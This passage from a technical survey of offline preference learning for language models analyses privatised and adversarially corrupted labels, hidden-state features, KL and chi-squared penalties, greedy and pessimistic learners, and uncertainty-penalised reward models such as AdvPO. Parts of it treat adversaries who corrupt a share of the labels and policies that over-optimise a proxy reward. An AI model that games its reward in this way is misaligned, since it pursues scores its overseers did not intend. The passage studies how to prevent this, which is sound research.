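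Fitting the usual model to these reports would bias the estimate. If one response wins 73 per cent of the time, it wins only 61 per cent of the reported comparisons at ε = 1, and the estimated reward gap is 0.43 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues correct this by replacing each report z, which is 0 or 1, with

c(ε)·(z + σ(ε) − 1), where c(ε) = (eᵋ + 1)/(eᵋ − 1).

The expected value of the corrected label is the true label. At ε = 1 the corrected labels are 1.58 and −0.58, so they lie 2.16 apart instead of 1.

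The matrix and the curvature of the loss do not depend on the labels, so they stay the same. The noise is c(ε) times as large, which makes the statistical part of the radius c(ε) times as large. Keeping that part constant takes c(ε)² times as many comparisons.

| Privacy budget ε | True reports | c(ε) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
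| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20 | 400 times |

The rule for λ becomes c(ε)²A/B². The same correction works for accidental errors at a known rate. If annotators click the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, c is 1.11 and they need to supply about 23 per cent more labels.

Deliberate corruption is worse. Zhou and colleagues let an adversary inspect the dataset and then set up to αn labels to any value. The adversary may act before or after privatisation, and the radius depends on which. Up to a constant C, it is

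√α/γ + (c(ε)/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ if corruption comes first,

c(ε)√α/γ + (c(ε)/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n) + B√λ if privatisation comes first.

The part with √α does not contain n, so more data cannot remove it as long as the adversary controls the same share of the labels. The proof needs only one extra step. Let bᵢ be the change that the adversary makes to the i-th corrected label. At most αn of these are non-zero. If each is at most ζ, the vector b has squared length at most αnζ². The matrix K from the earlier proof has no eigenvalue above 1/n, so the squared length of the change in the gradient is

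bᵀKb ≤ (1/n)·αnζ² = αζ².

Honest label errors are random and tend to cancel, but an adversary can choose changes that all push the estimate in the same direction.

The order of corruption and privatisation matters because of ζ. An adversary who acts before privatisation changes a true label by at most 1. The false labels are then privatised like any others, which flips some of them back. An adversary who acts after privatisation changes the privatised report, and the correction multiplies that change by c(ε).

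An adversary can actually cause an error of order √α. If 1 per cent of the comparisons are about humour, an adversary who controls 1 per cent of the labels can set the humour weight to any value. An error of 1 in that weight has a weighted length of √0.01 = √α. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, changing two labels changes humour's record from 3 wins in 4 to 1 in 4, and its estimated weight from 1.10 to −1.10.

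An adversary has less power if many comparisons test every direction. When the smallest eigenvalue of Σ∞ is s, Zhou and colleagues bound the ordinary length of the error, and the part due to corruption is proportional to α/(γs). If α is smaller than s, this bound is better than the one obtained by converting the weighted bound. They conjecture that the extra factor of c(ε) is unavoidable with such coverage, but that a better analysis could reduce the factor to √c(ε) when such coverage is absent.

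The corruption part can make the whole bound useless. With L = B = C = 1, corrupting 1 per cent of the labels adds 0.95 to the radius, or 2.1 if the corruption happens after privatisation at ε = 1. In the balanced ten-feature example, the norm bound alone already limits the weighted error to 1.3, so a larger radius adds no information.

Corruption also changes the best λ. Zhou and colleagues let λ shrink roughly as 1/n, which is harmless for target policies with a moderate relative condition number. But for a null direction, the squared policy bound then contains α/(γ²λ), which grows in proportion to n. Balancing the ridge term against the rest of the radius, as for clean data, gives a λ of about (c(ε)²A + α/γ²)/B² when corruption comes first. This λ never falls below α/(γ²B²), which is 0.91 for 1 per cent corruption with L = B = 1.

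Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the order on a neural network. They used GPT-4o to write 1,697 financial scenarios, each with a preferred low-risk response and a high-risk one. They trained GPT2-large on 85 per cent of these with a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge the trained model's responses against those of the model before preference training. Corruption always flipped a random 10 per cent of labels away from the truth. The table gives the mean win rate and standard deviation over five runs. The shares of wrong labels follow from the flip rates.

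| Privacy budget ε | Order | Wrong labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corruption first | 31.5% | 69.6 ± 5.1 |
| 1 | Privatisation first | 34.2% | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 0.5 | Corruption first | 40.2% | 64.4 ± 2.8 |
| 0.5 | Privatisation first | 44.0% | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

The differences are in the predicted direction, but with five runs, the difference at ε = 1 could be due to chance. The method has no confidence set, so the test provides no evidence about the radius or the choice of λ.

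### Features computed from an estimated hidden state

The features can be wrong as well as the labels. The quality of a response may depend on the user's goals or level of knowledge, but an assistant sees the user's messages and not these. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates such a hidden state. The learner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the history so far, and averages the features over it. If the belief assigns probability 0.7 to the user being an expert, the expert's features get a weight of 0.7 and the novice's get 0.3.

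The learner updates its belief using an estimated model of how states change and produce observations. If the correct belief was 0.5, the error in total variation, a distance between probability distributions, is 0.2. Let b be the average error per step. Over two trajectories of H steps, the estimated feature difference x̃ is then within D = 4HLb of the true difference x. The annotators' choices depend on x, but the learner uses x̃ to fit its model and build its matrix Σ̃.

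Zolnouri and Cayci write ζ for the ridge parameter λ. Apart from a constant and a logarithm in the statistical term, their bound on the error in the norm of Σ̃ + λI is

(1/γ)·√(d/n) + (2D/(γ√λ))·(1 + HLB/2) + 2B√λ.

The statistical term shrinks with n and depends on λ only through the logarithm. The term 2B√λ is the usual price of the ridge.

The mismatch term comes from the gradient of the loss at θ*. Replacing x with x̃ changes each comparison's contribution in two ways. The label error, which is at most 1, multiplies a vector that is off by up to D. The predicted probability also changes by at most DB/4, and this change multiplies a vector of length up to 2HL. Together these add at most D(1 + HLB/2) per comparison, and they need not average to zero across comparisons. The proof measures the gradient in the norm defined by (Σ̃ + λI)⁻¹, which is at most 1/√λ times the Euclidean norm because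 every eigenvalue of Σ̃ + λI is at least λ.

For clean data, λ should shrink like 1/n. Here that choice would make the mismatch term grow like √n, so collecting more comparisons would eventually make the bound worse. Write P for (2D/γ)(1 + HLB/2). The sum P/√λ + 2B√λ is smallest at

λ = P/(2B) = (D/(γB))·(1 + HLB/2),

where the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(2BP). The best λ is therefore proportional to the feature error D, and the error that remains with unlimited comparisons is proportional to √D. The policy bound also contains the coverage term, but the balancing argument for clean data still applies because the mismatch term falls as λ rises.

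Zolnouri and Cayci set λ slightly above 16H²L²b(1 + b), which is also nearly proportional to D when b is small. Their proof bounds the clean part of the gradient with the true matrix Σ and then has to switch to Σ̃. The switch works only if λ exceeds the difference between the two matrices, which can be as large as 16H²L²b(1 + b) in any direction.

The following example shows why some fixed ridge is necessary. Suppose no compared responses differ in humour, but errors in the estimated features make humour appear to differ by 0.1 in every pair, with a random sign. Σ̃ then has an eigenvalue of 0.01 along the humour axis, so 10,000 comparisons count as much as 100 comparisons with a humour difference of 1. The labels do not depend on these apparent differences, so the estimated humour weight tends to 0 whatever the true weight is. If the true weight is 1, the Σ̃-weighted length of the error tends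 to 0.1 as n grows, while a confidence set built for clean data shrinks around the wrong value.

In this case a λ of about 0.01, or D², is enough to outweigh the false evidence. A different division of the gradient suggests that this holds more generally. Each residual, the label minus the prediction from x̃, is the sum of the true label error and the error in the prediction, and the gradient multiplies both by x̃. If the labels depend on the trajectories only through the true features, the label errors average to zero given x̃, so the usual tail bound applies directly to Σ̃. Each prediction error is at most DB/4 and has the same effect as changing a label by that amount. By the argument for corrupted labels, these errors add at most DB/4 to the gradient's length in the inverse norm, whatever λ is. The mismatch part of the radius becomes DB/(2γ), and balancing it against 2B√λ gives λ = D²/(16γ²).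 This λ is still independent of n, but for small feature errors it is much smaller than the value that Zolnouri and Cayci prescribe.

Better state estimates reduce D, and the learner can improve them with unlabelled trajectories. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected belief error stays below the error added in one step divided by 1 − m, where m = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) must be less than 1. κ₁ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states, and κ₂ is the smallest overlap between any two states' observation distributions. If both overlaps are 0.6, m is 0.88 and the expected belief error can be up to 8.3 times the one-step error. The condition that m be less than 1 is demanding. If observations identify the state perfectly, for example, κ₂ is 0 and κ₁ must exceed 0.75.

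Their synthetic test of reward learning skips the state estimation and instead perturbs the beliefs by a set amount. It uses 20 hidden states, 5 features, 10 steps, L = 0.1 and B = 1, with belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30 and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. Over 100 trials at each setting, the median error in the weighted norm always stayed below the bound and fell as the number of comparisons increased. For a given number of comparisons, it was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

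The last result is uninformative because the error could not have exceeded the bound. At a belief error of 0.05, the prescribed λ is 0.88 and the bound is 8.0 even with unlimited comparisons, while the norm bound alone keeps the error below 4.5. The comparison across belief errors is also hard to interpret, because λ is part of the norm that measures the error and its prescribed value rises from 0.88 to 6.6 over the range tested. In directions with eigenvalues up to 0.8, the largest possible average eigenvalue in this test, the same mistake in θ would measure two to three times as large at the highest belief error as at the lowest. With the alternative division of the gradient, the mismatch part at a belief error of 0.05 falls from 6.1 to 0.95.

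## General reward models, KL penalties and whether pessimism is needed

A confidence ellipsoid bounds the error in a vector of weights, so it only makes sense for a reward that is linear in known features. When engineers train every layer of the reward model, the learner can instead keep the set of all reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. Zhan and colleagues build their pessimistic method on this kind of set.

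### Rewards that fit the labels

They start from a class of candidate rewards, such as linear functions or neural networks, and assume that it contains the true reward r* and that every candidate takes values between 0 and r_max. Let ℓ(r) be the log-likelihood of the labels under r, and r̂ the candidate with the highest likelihood. The confidence set is

{r in the class : ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r) ≤ W}, where W = c·log(N/δ).

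Here c is an unspecified constant, and N measures the size of the class by the number of brackets needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every candidate. Each bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, at most 1/n apart. For linear rewards, log N is at most of order d·log(LBn), so W has the same form as the cut-off in the log-loss set.

The learner applies the same pessimistic rule as before to this set, with values measured relative to a reference policy. The earlier proof only needs the set to contain r*, so what remains is to bound how far pessimism can undervalue the target policy. Write g_r for the reward gap between two responses under r. With high probability, every r in the set satisfies, up to a constant,

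E_data[(g_r* − g_r)²] ≤ log(N/δ)/(γ²n),

where E_data averages over pairs like those in the dataset and γ is the smallest logistic slope for gaps up to r_max. A coverage coefficient carries this over to the target policy:

𝒞 = the maximum over r of E_target[g_r* − g_r] / √(E_data[(g_r* − g_r)²]),

or 0 if that is negative. E_target compares a response from the target policy with one from the reference policy. The loss is then at most of order (𝒞/γ)·√(log(N/δ)/n).

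For linear rewards, g_r* − g_r equals (θ* − θ)ᵀx. If w is the target policy's average features minus the reference policy's, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives 𝒞 ≤ ‖w‖_{Σ†}, which is the coverage term without a ridge term. Zhan and colleagues therefore recover the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

No ridge term appears because no matrix has to be inverted. If two candidate rewards agree on all the data but differ on the target policy, 𝒞 is infinite. The bound r_max still keeps the learner's worst-case values finite, as the norm bound does for linear rewards, but it does not improve the stated guarantee.

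The factor 1/γ comes from measuring differences between choice probabilities in total variation, and it is larger than necessary. The same likelihood argument gives an upper bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the choice distributions. For a single label, that squared distance is at least about 0.1γ times the squared error in the reward gap, so a factor of 1/√γ is enough.

A larger reward class can remove the misspecification of linear models. In the earlier example, where a joke helps accurate responses and hurts wrong ones, a class that can represent both effects contains the true reward. If the data have no jokes in wrong responses, the confidence set includes some rewards that raise the score for such jokes and others that lower it, so the pessimistic learner avoids joking in wrong responses. However, a larger class also increases log N, which weakens the guarantee. For a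 network that depends smoothly on p parameters, the standard bound on log N grows like p·log n, which makes the guarantee vacuous for a billion parameters and any existing preference dataset.

The other drawback is that finding the best policy for the worst-case reward is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest replacing the constraint on the likelihood with a penalty.

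### An uncertainty ratio with λ in the denominator

A ridge returns in the ratio that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use for learners that collect labels as they go. For a new pair of responses, the uncertainty U is the maximum, over two candidate rewards R₁ and R₂, of

|g_R₁ − g_R₂| on the new pair / √(c₀ + the sum of (g_R₁ − g_R₂)² over past pairs).

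If two candidates agree on all past pairs and differ by h on the new one, the result is h/√c₀ instead of infinity. Wu and colleagues write λ for c₀, but their constant has units of squared reward, so it can't be used directly as the λ of the covariance matrix.

The linear case gives the conversion. The difference between two candidates is Δᵀx, where Δ has length at most 2B. Lengthening Δ raises the ratio, so the maximum is at length 2B, where c₀ equals c₀‖Δ‖²/(4B²). With λ = c₀/(4B²n), the denominator becomes √(n·Δᵀ(Σ + λI)Δ), and maximising over directions gives

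U = ‖x‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹} / √n.

The general ratio therefore equals the ridge-regularised uncertainty of a linear model. Setting c₀ = 1 and B = 1 gives λ = 1/(4n), and this 1/n order suits the offline bound.

Wu and colleagues define the eluder dimension as the sum of min(1, U²) over the worst possible sequence of pairs. For linear rewards, it is at most twice the log-determinant from the bound for adaptive data. The eluder dimension appears only in their online theorems. Their offline theorem contains no λ because it assumes coverage.

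### Why a KL penalty allows a faster rate

The policies in those theorems maximise a regularised objective,

J_η(π) = E[r*(s, a)] − η·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy. (Several of these papers write η for the reciprocal of the penalty's weight. Here η remains the weight itself.) As before, the best policy for a reward r gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a | s)·exp(r(s, a)/η).

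Without the KL penalty, the objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum is usually at a corner, where one response gets all the probability. A small error in the estimated rewards can then move the policy to another corner. The KL penalty is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Subtracting it gives the objective a rounded peak, near which a small change in the policy lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of that change.

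For a policy built from r̂, the loss is exactly

J_η(π*_η) − J_η(π̂) = η·KL(π̂ ‖ π*_η) = (1/(2η))·E[Var(r̂ − r*)],

where π*_η is the best regularised policy. The variance is over responses drawn from π_t, the best policy for a reward t·r̂ + (1 − t)·r* somewhere between the estimate and the truth. Suppose there are two responses with equal reference probabilities, a true reward gap of 1 and η = 1. Overestimating the gap by 0.2 loses 0.0037, and overestimating it by 0.1 loses 0.00095, about a quarter as much. Reward errors shrink like 1/√n, so the loss shrinks like 1/n, and the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

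Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) first proved a rate of this kind in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They bound the loss by the average squared error under π_t, divided by η. Their algorithm is not purely offline because it collects labels for a second batch of responses from an intermediate policy. It also requires π₀ to cover every response. They also prove a lower bound of order min(1/(ηε), 1/ε²), so the fast rate is possible only when ε is below η.

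The fast rate applies to the regularised objective and helps much less when the goal is to maximise true reward. Suppose the best response to a prompt has reference probability p. A policy that always gives this response incurs a penalty of η·log(1/p), so the best regularised policy can fall short of the best reward by that much. To get within ε of the best reward, the learner can set η to ε/(2·log(1/p)) and aim for a regularised loss of ε/2. But 1/(ηε) is then of order 1/ε², so the fast rate is consistent with the lower bounds for learning without a penalty.

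### Pessimism with a KL penalty

The exact formula averages the error over π_t, which depends on the estimate, so data that cover only the best policy may not control that error. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (February 2025), Zhao, Ji and colleagues solve this with pessimism and obtain the 1/ε rate when the data cover only π*_η. Their main theorem is for numerical reward labels, but they extend it to Bradley-Terry comparisons with a version of the coverage measure based on reward differences.

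Like the method of Jin and colleagues, theirs subtracts an uncertainty penalty from every estimated reward. Write Δ for the penalised estimate minus the truth, which with high probability is never positive. As t rises from 0 to 1, π_t multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(tΔ/η). This moves probability towards responses with Δ near zero, which are the ones with small errors, so the average of Δ² falls. It is therefore largest at t = 0, where π_t is the best policy π*_η. Hence

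J_η(π*_η) − J_η(π̂) ≤ (1/η)·E_{π*_η}[Δ²].

The number of samples needed is of order D²·log N/(ηε), where D² is the average uncertainty of the best policy's responses. For linear rewards, the uncertainty of a response is the squared length of its feature vector, weighted by the inverse covariance matrix. Zhao and colleagues mention ridge regularisation only as an option for estimating that matrix in practice.

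They also show that some multiplicative dependence on coverage is unavoidable for small ε. Their lower bound uses the largest ratio of π*_η to π₀ instead of D², so the two bounds don't quite match. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this ratio is at most exp(1/η) because the penalty keeps the best policy near π₀. The same limit applies to every estimated policy, which suggests that pessimism might be unnecessary.

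### What the greedy guarantees require

Wu and colleagues use that observation to prove a guarantee for the greedy learner, which plugs r̂ into the formula for the best regularised policy. Unlike the earlier greedy policy, the resulting policy is stochastic and stays near π₀.

Their theorem for Bradley-Terry comparisons requires

n ≥ (6/η)·exp(2/η + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of candidate rewards and C is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under π₀ and its frequency in the data. They describe this as single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is π₀, not the best one. Covering π₀ is enough because every candidate policy's probabilities are within a factor of exp(1/η) of it.

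If annotators compare responses drawn from π₀, we can take C = 1. With log(N/δ) = 30 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 36,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 24 trillion at η = 0.1. If the best response has reference probability 0.01, getting within 0.1 of the best reward with the choice of η above makes exp(2/η) about 10⁸⁰. The greedy guarantee is therefore only useful when the penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards. The simulations by Wu and colleagues do not test the offline theorem because they are online. In them, the greedy learner did slightly worse than learners that added an exploration bonus.

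A KL penalty alone does not prevent greedy learning from failing on bad data. In the four-action example of greedy failure, with η = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the unlucky label lowers the greedy policy's value on the regularised objective by 0.83, however many comparisons the dataset contains. The theorem does not apply there because C grows without limit.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (April 2026) defines the loss as the true reward given up by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, with no KL penalty. For data drawn from π₀, Kang proves that the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, so order log(1/ε) comparisons are enough for an expected loss of ε.

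The rate at which the bound falls depends on the smallest increase in expected log-loss per comparison that results from ranking the wrong response first. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and this increase is 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of e for every 9.3 million additional comparisons.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that, under every candidate reward and not just the true one, the best response to each prompt beats the runner-up by some fixed margin. But if we gradually change one candidate into another with a different best response, two responses must tie for best at some point. The assumption therefore excludes any connected class in which the best response to some prompt varies. It fails for linear rewards with all weights up to length B, because θ = 0 makes every response tie. The theorem is nontrivial only for disconnected classes, such as a finite list of candidates.

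Kang acknowledges that the class in the simulation violates the condition. The simulated problem has six responses and a true margin of at least 0.27. Over datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, against 65.6 per cent for a curve proportional to 1/n, but the exponential curve had two free parameters and the other had one.

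### Exponential rates for a fixed problem

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, by Chen and Tan, proves an exponential rate for linear rewards when each prompt has a unique best response under the true reward. The result does not need a margin in every candidate reward. Their method, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), uses no confidence set and no λ.

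For each pair of responses that annotators compared, RL-LOW estimates the reward gap by computing the win rate, clipping it to the range that the known reward bound allows, and converting it to log-odds. To estimate the gap for a new pair, it writes that pair's feature difference w as a weighted sum of the compared pairs' feature differences and adds up their log-odds with the same weights. If more than one set of weights works, RL-LOW chooses the set with the smallest sum of uⱼ²/Nⱼ, a proxy for the variance, where uⱼ is the weight on pair j and Nⱼ is that pair's share of the data. It then returns the response with the highest estimated reward.

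Chen and Tan prove that for large enough n the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(C·H)), where C depends on the reward bound. The hardness H is the largest value, over prompts and wrong responses, of the minimised sum divided by the squared reward gap to the best response. Solving the minimisation with a Lagrange multiplier shows that the minimised sum equals wᵀΣ†w. So

H = the maximum of ‖w‖²_{Σ†} / (reward gap)²,

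which is the squared coverage term without a ridge, divided by the squared gap. They also prove a lower bound with the same order of exponent.

In the accuracy and humour example, w = (1, −1) for the accurate, dull response against the funny, wrong one. The minimised sum is 1/0.96 + 1/0.04 = 26 and the true gap is 1, so H = 26. RL-LOW estimates the gap as 0.99 − 1.10 = −0.11 and picks the funny response, as the greedy policy did. If the accuracy weight were known to be 1, the chance of this mistake would fall from 31 per cent to 0.1 per cent as the number of comparisons about humour rose from 4 to 40.

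Chen and Tan did not analyse the pessimistic MLE in the same way because its guarantee can fail with probability δ. An exponentially small expected loss would require setting δ to about exp(−n/H), and H is unknown. A partial remedy is to set δ to exp(−√n). The confidence radius then still shrinks to zero, and for a finite number of deterministic policies the pessimistic learner eventually picks the best one with probability at least 1 − exp(−√n), if the compared differences span those between policies. This bound on the failure probability falls more slowly than an exponential in n but faster than any inverse power of n.

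Greedy maximum likelihood needs no such adjustment. The ridge-free bound holds for every δ, and it implies that the greedy policy makes a given mistake with probability at most

exp(d − γ²n·(reward gap)²/(3‖w‖²_{Σ†})).

This is an exponential rate with the same ratio in the exponent, but the constants are poor. In the toy example with B = 2, the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 14,000 comparisons.

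RL-LOW has a worst-case bound of order 1/√n, compared with the √(log n/n) that Chen and Tan derive for the expected loss of the pessimistic MLE. This small improvement needs stronger conditions on the data. The differences between compared responses must span the differences between all responses to the same prompt, not just those that matter for the best policy. RL-LOW also needs repeated labels for the same pair. With a reward bound of 1 and a single label per pair, the clipped log-odds are always 2 or −2, and for a true gap of 2 they average about 1.5 however many such pairs the data contain. Preference datasets for language models seldom repeat a pair often enough to remove this bias.

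### Which claims are compatible

| Result | Loss measured in | Data must cover | Comparisons for a loss of ε | Kind of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism: Zhu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues | Reward | Best policy | 1/ε² | Worst-case |
| Pessimism: Zhao and colleagues | Regularised objective | Best regularised policy | 1/(ηε) | Worst-case |
| Greedy: Wu and colleagues | Regularised objective | Reference policy | exp(2/η)/(ηε) | Worst-case |
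| Greedy: Kang | Reward of top response | Reference policy | log(1/ε) | Class with a uniform margin |
| RL-LOW: Chen and Tan | Reward | All response differences | H·log(1/ε) | Fixed problem, large n |

The greedy failure example is consistent with all of these theorems because its single decisive comparison makes the hardness H grow with n. Once n exceeds about 100, n/H stays at 1, so an exponential bound never becomes small. If decisive comparisons made up a constant share of the data, H would be constant and the bound would fall exponentially with n.

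Similarly, the 1/√n lower bounds are compatible with exponential rates because the reward gap in the hard problems used to prove them shrinks as n grows.

Greedy learning can be efficient, but pessimism is still needed in some cases. Greedy learning has some theoretical support when the comparisons come from π₀ and the policy stays close to π₀. If the data came from another source, or the KL penalty is weak, the greedy guarantees either do not apply or become too weak to use. The pessimistic guarantees depend only on how well the data cover the target.

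### Chi-squared preference optimisation

A learner can also keep pessimism and avoid computing a confidence set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation and replace it with the chi-squared divergence,

D(π ‖ π₀) = ½·E_{π₀}[(π/π₀ − 1)²].

This divergence is closely related to the ellipsoid. Suppose each response has its own feature, annotators compare independent draws from π₀, and the reference vector v is π₀'s average feature vector. Then the squared coverage term, computed from the population matrix without a ridge term, equals D(π ‖ π₀).

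If a policy gives probability ½ to a response whose reference probability is 0.01, the chi-squared divergence is 12 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the reference probability is 0.0001 instead, the data contain a hundredth as many examples of that response. The chi-squared divergence rises a hundredfold, to about 1,250, but the KL divergence rises only to 3.9.

The chi-squared penalty produces pessimism through a short calculation. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward under π₀, after removing shifts that depend only on the prompt, and let C_π be the average of π/π₀ under π. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the error in any policy's value relative to π₀ is at most e√C_π, which is at most βC_π + e²/(4β) for any β > 0. Subtracting this amount from the estimated value gives a lower bound on the true value of every policy at once. A learner that maximises the estimated value minus βC_π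 therefore loses at most

2βC* + e²/(2β)

compared with any target policy, where C* is the target's value of C_π. The best β makes this 2e√C*, so the data need to cover only the target.

Huang and colleagues get a practical algorithm by changing one line of DPO. DPO represents a response's reward as a multiple of log(π/π₀), and their chi-squared version replaces this log with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). For a response to become 100 times as likely as under π₀, its reward must exceed that of a response whose probability stays the same by 4.6 times the penalty coefficient in DPO, and by 104 times in the chi-squared version. They prove that the modified algorithm is still pessimistic and that its guarantee requires the data to cover only a single policy, even for general policy classes.

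The method assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the compared responses are drawn from π₀, and that rewards have a known limit, which it uses to clip the implied reward gaps. It also doesn't use the information that features share across responses. If π₀ rarely produces a particular accurate response, the chi-squared penalty treats that response as uncertain, even if thousands of other comparisons show that annotators like accuracy. The ellipsoid would use those comparisons. The method has no λ to choose, but it still has β, whose best value depends on the unknown C*.

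Strongly convex divergences such as chi-squared also give a fast rate if the objective includes the penalty. Zhao and colleagues show that a greedy learner then needs on the order of 1/ε samples, with no coverage condition. Huang and colleagues measure only true reward, so coverage still matters in their setting.

### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Cen, Mei and colleagues proposed value-incentivised preference optimisation in 2024. For offline data, it lowers the value that the fitted reward promises. The learner fits the reward by maximising

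ℓ(r) − α·V(r),

where V(r) is the regularised value of the best policy under r, and α sets the amount of pessimism. Shifting r so that its average under π₀ is zero for every prompt removes the unidentified constants. The best policy π for r then satisfies V(r) = η·KL(π₀ ‖ π), so the penalty adds αη·E_{π₀}[log π] to the DPO objective, up to a constant. This extra term rewards the policy for keeping probability on the reference policy's responses, much as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does.

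In the accuracy and humour example, suppose the new prompt's two responses have equal reference probabilities and η is close to zero. Without the value penalty, the learner almost always picks the funny, wrong response. With the penalty, moving the two weights together reduces the likelihood only slightly, and the best policy picks the funny response with probability 0.5 + 0.08/α, which is 58 per cent at α = 1 and 51 per cent at α = 10. The penalty moves the policy back towards the reference, as pessimism with a confidence set would.

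A confidence-set learner finds the worst reward for each policy, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Value-incentivised optimisation reverses the order. It finds the best policy for each reward, then chooses a reward under which that policy's value is low. The two orders give the same answer when the minimum over rewards and the maximum over policies can be exchanged, as they can for linear rewards in a convex set if all policies are allowed. Huang and colleagues report that existing single-policy guarantees for the value-incentivised objective rely on a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy. They show that without this condition the objective can fail to achieve such a guarantee.

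## Tests with neural reward models

The theory assumes a feature map that does not depend on the labels. Reward models built from language models usually violate this assumption because engineers train the whole network on the comparisons. Researchers can still compute a covariance matrix from the network's last layer, and several groups have tested whether the resulting uncertainty measure leads to better policies.

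Confidence bounds and regularisation are meant to prevent reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this failure in 2022 with a set-up that later work copied. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the comparisons. A smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and a policy trains on the proxy's scores. Since the gold model can score any response, researchers can track the true quality throughout training. Typically both scores rise at first, and then the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

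### Building the matrix

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute their uncertainty measure after reward training has finished. They record the last-layer features of every chosen and rejected response and form

M = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over all these responses.

M contains single responses, where the theory uses differences. For a pair with features φ₀ and φ₁,

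φ₀φ₀ᵀ + φ₁φ₁ᵀ = ½(φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ + ½(φ₁ + φ₀)(φ₁ + φ₀)ᵀ.

The difference term is half of what the pair adds to nΣ. The sum term also counts as evidence in M, although the labels depend only on differences. If both responses in every pair are funny, M has a large entry for humour, but no label compares a funny response with an unfunny one.

This also invalidates the proof that the ellipsoid contains the true weights. The proof bounds the M-weighted distance between two weight vectors by the difference between their loss gradients. Two vectors that differ only in the humour weight predict the same choices for these pairs, so their gradients are equal, but the M-weighted distance between them is positive.

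The method, AdvPO, then applies the pessimistic rule from the policy guarantee. Let w be the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses to the same prompts, and b the confidence radius. The worst weights in the ellipsoid reduce the reward of each response by

b·φ(s, a)ᵀM⁻¹w / ‖w‖_{M⁻¹},

and the policy trains on the reduced rewards. A response loses reward if it moves the policy's average further in the direction in which it is already uncertain.

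The computation needs little memory or arithmetic. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, M has 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Inverting it, which is necessary only once, takes about as much arithmetic as running ten tokens through the model. Each new response takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the model needs for a single token. An ensemble, by contrast, has to keep several reward models in memory.

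Zhang and colleagues give no value for λ, which they describe only as a regulariser for the inversion. They tune b² over 1, 5, 10 and 15, and keep the value that stabilises the uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses λ for a penalty weight rather than a ridge, picking the best of N responses by reward minus λ times an uncertainty estimate.

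### Does the penalty improve the policy?

In their gold-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. They mislabelled 30 per cent of the pairs at random and removed the KL penalty to provoke over-optimisation. With PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, the gold reward eventually fell on both datasets, but AdvPO largely prevented this. The uncertainty measure also rose with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

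They then trained reward models on real human preferences. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies' responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and 100 from TL;DR. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small additions to a network instead of all its weights.

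| AdvPO's opponent | HH: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Same matrix, penalty on each response separately | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| LoRA ensemble of five | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

AdvPO's large margin over PPO on TL;DR comes partly from the reference responses, so the fairest test of the penalty is against PPO that also uses them. In that comparison, AdvPO won 71 times and lost 50 on HH, and won 55 and lost 39 on TL;DR. Either result alone could be chance, but the two together probably aren't. AdvPO's advantage over the separate penalties agrees with the theory, since averaging the features first gives a smaller penalty.

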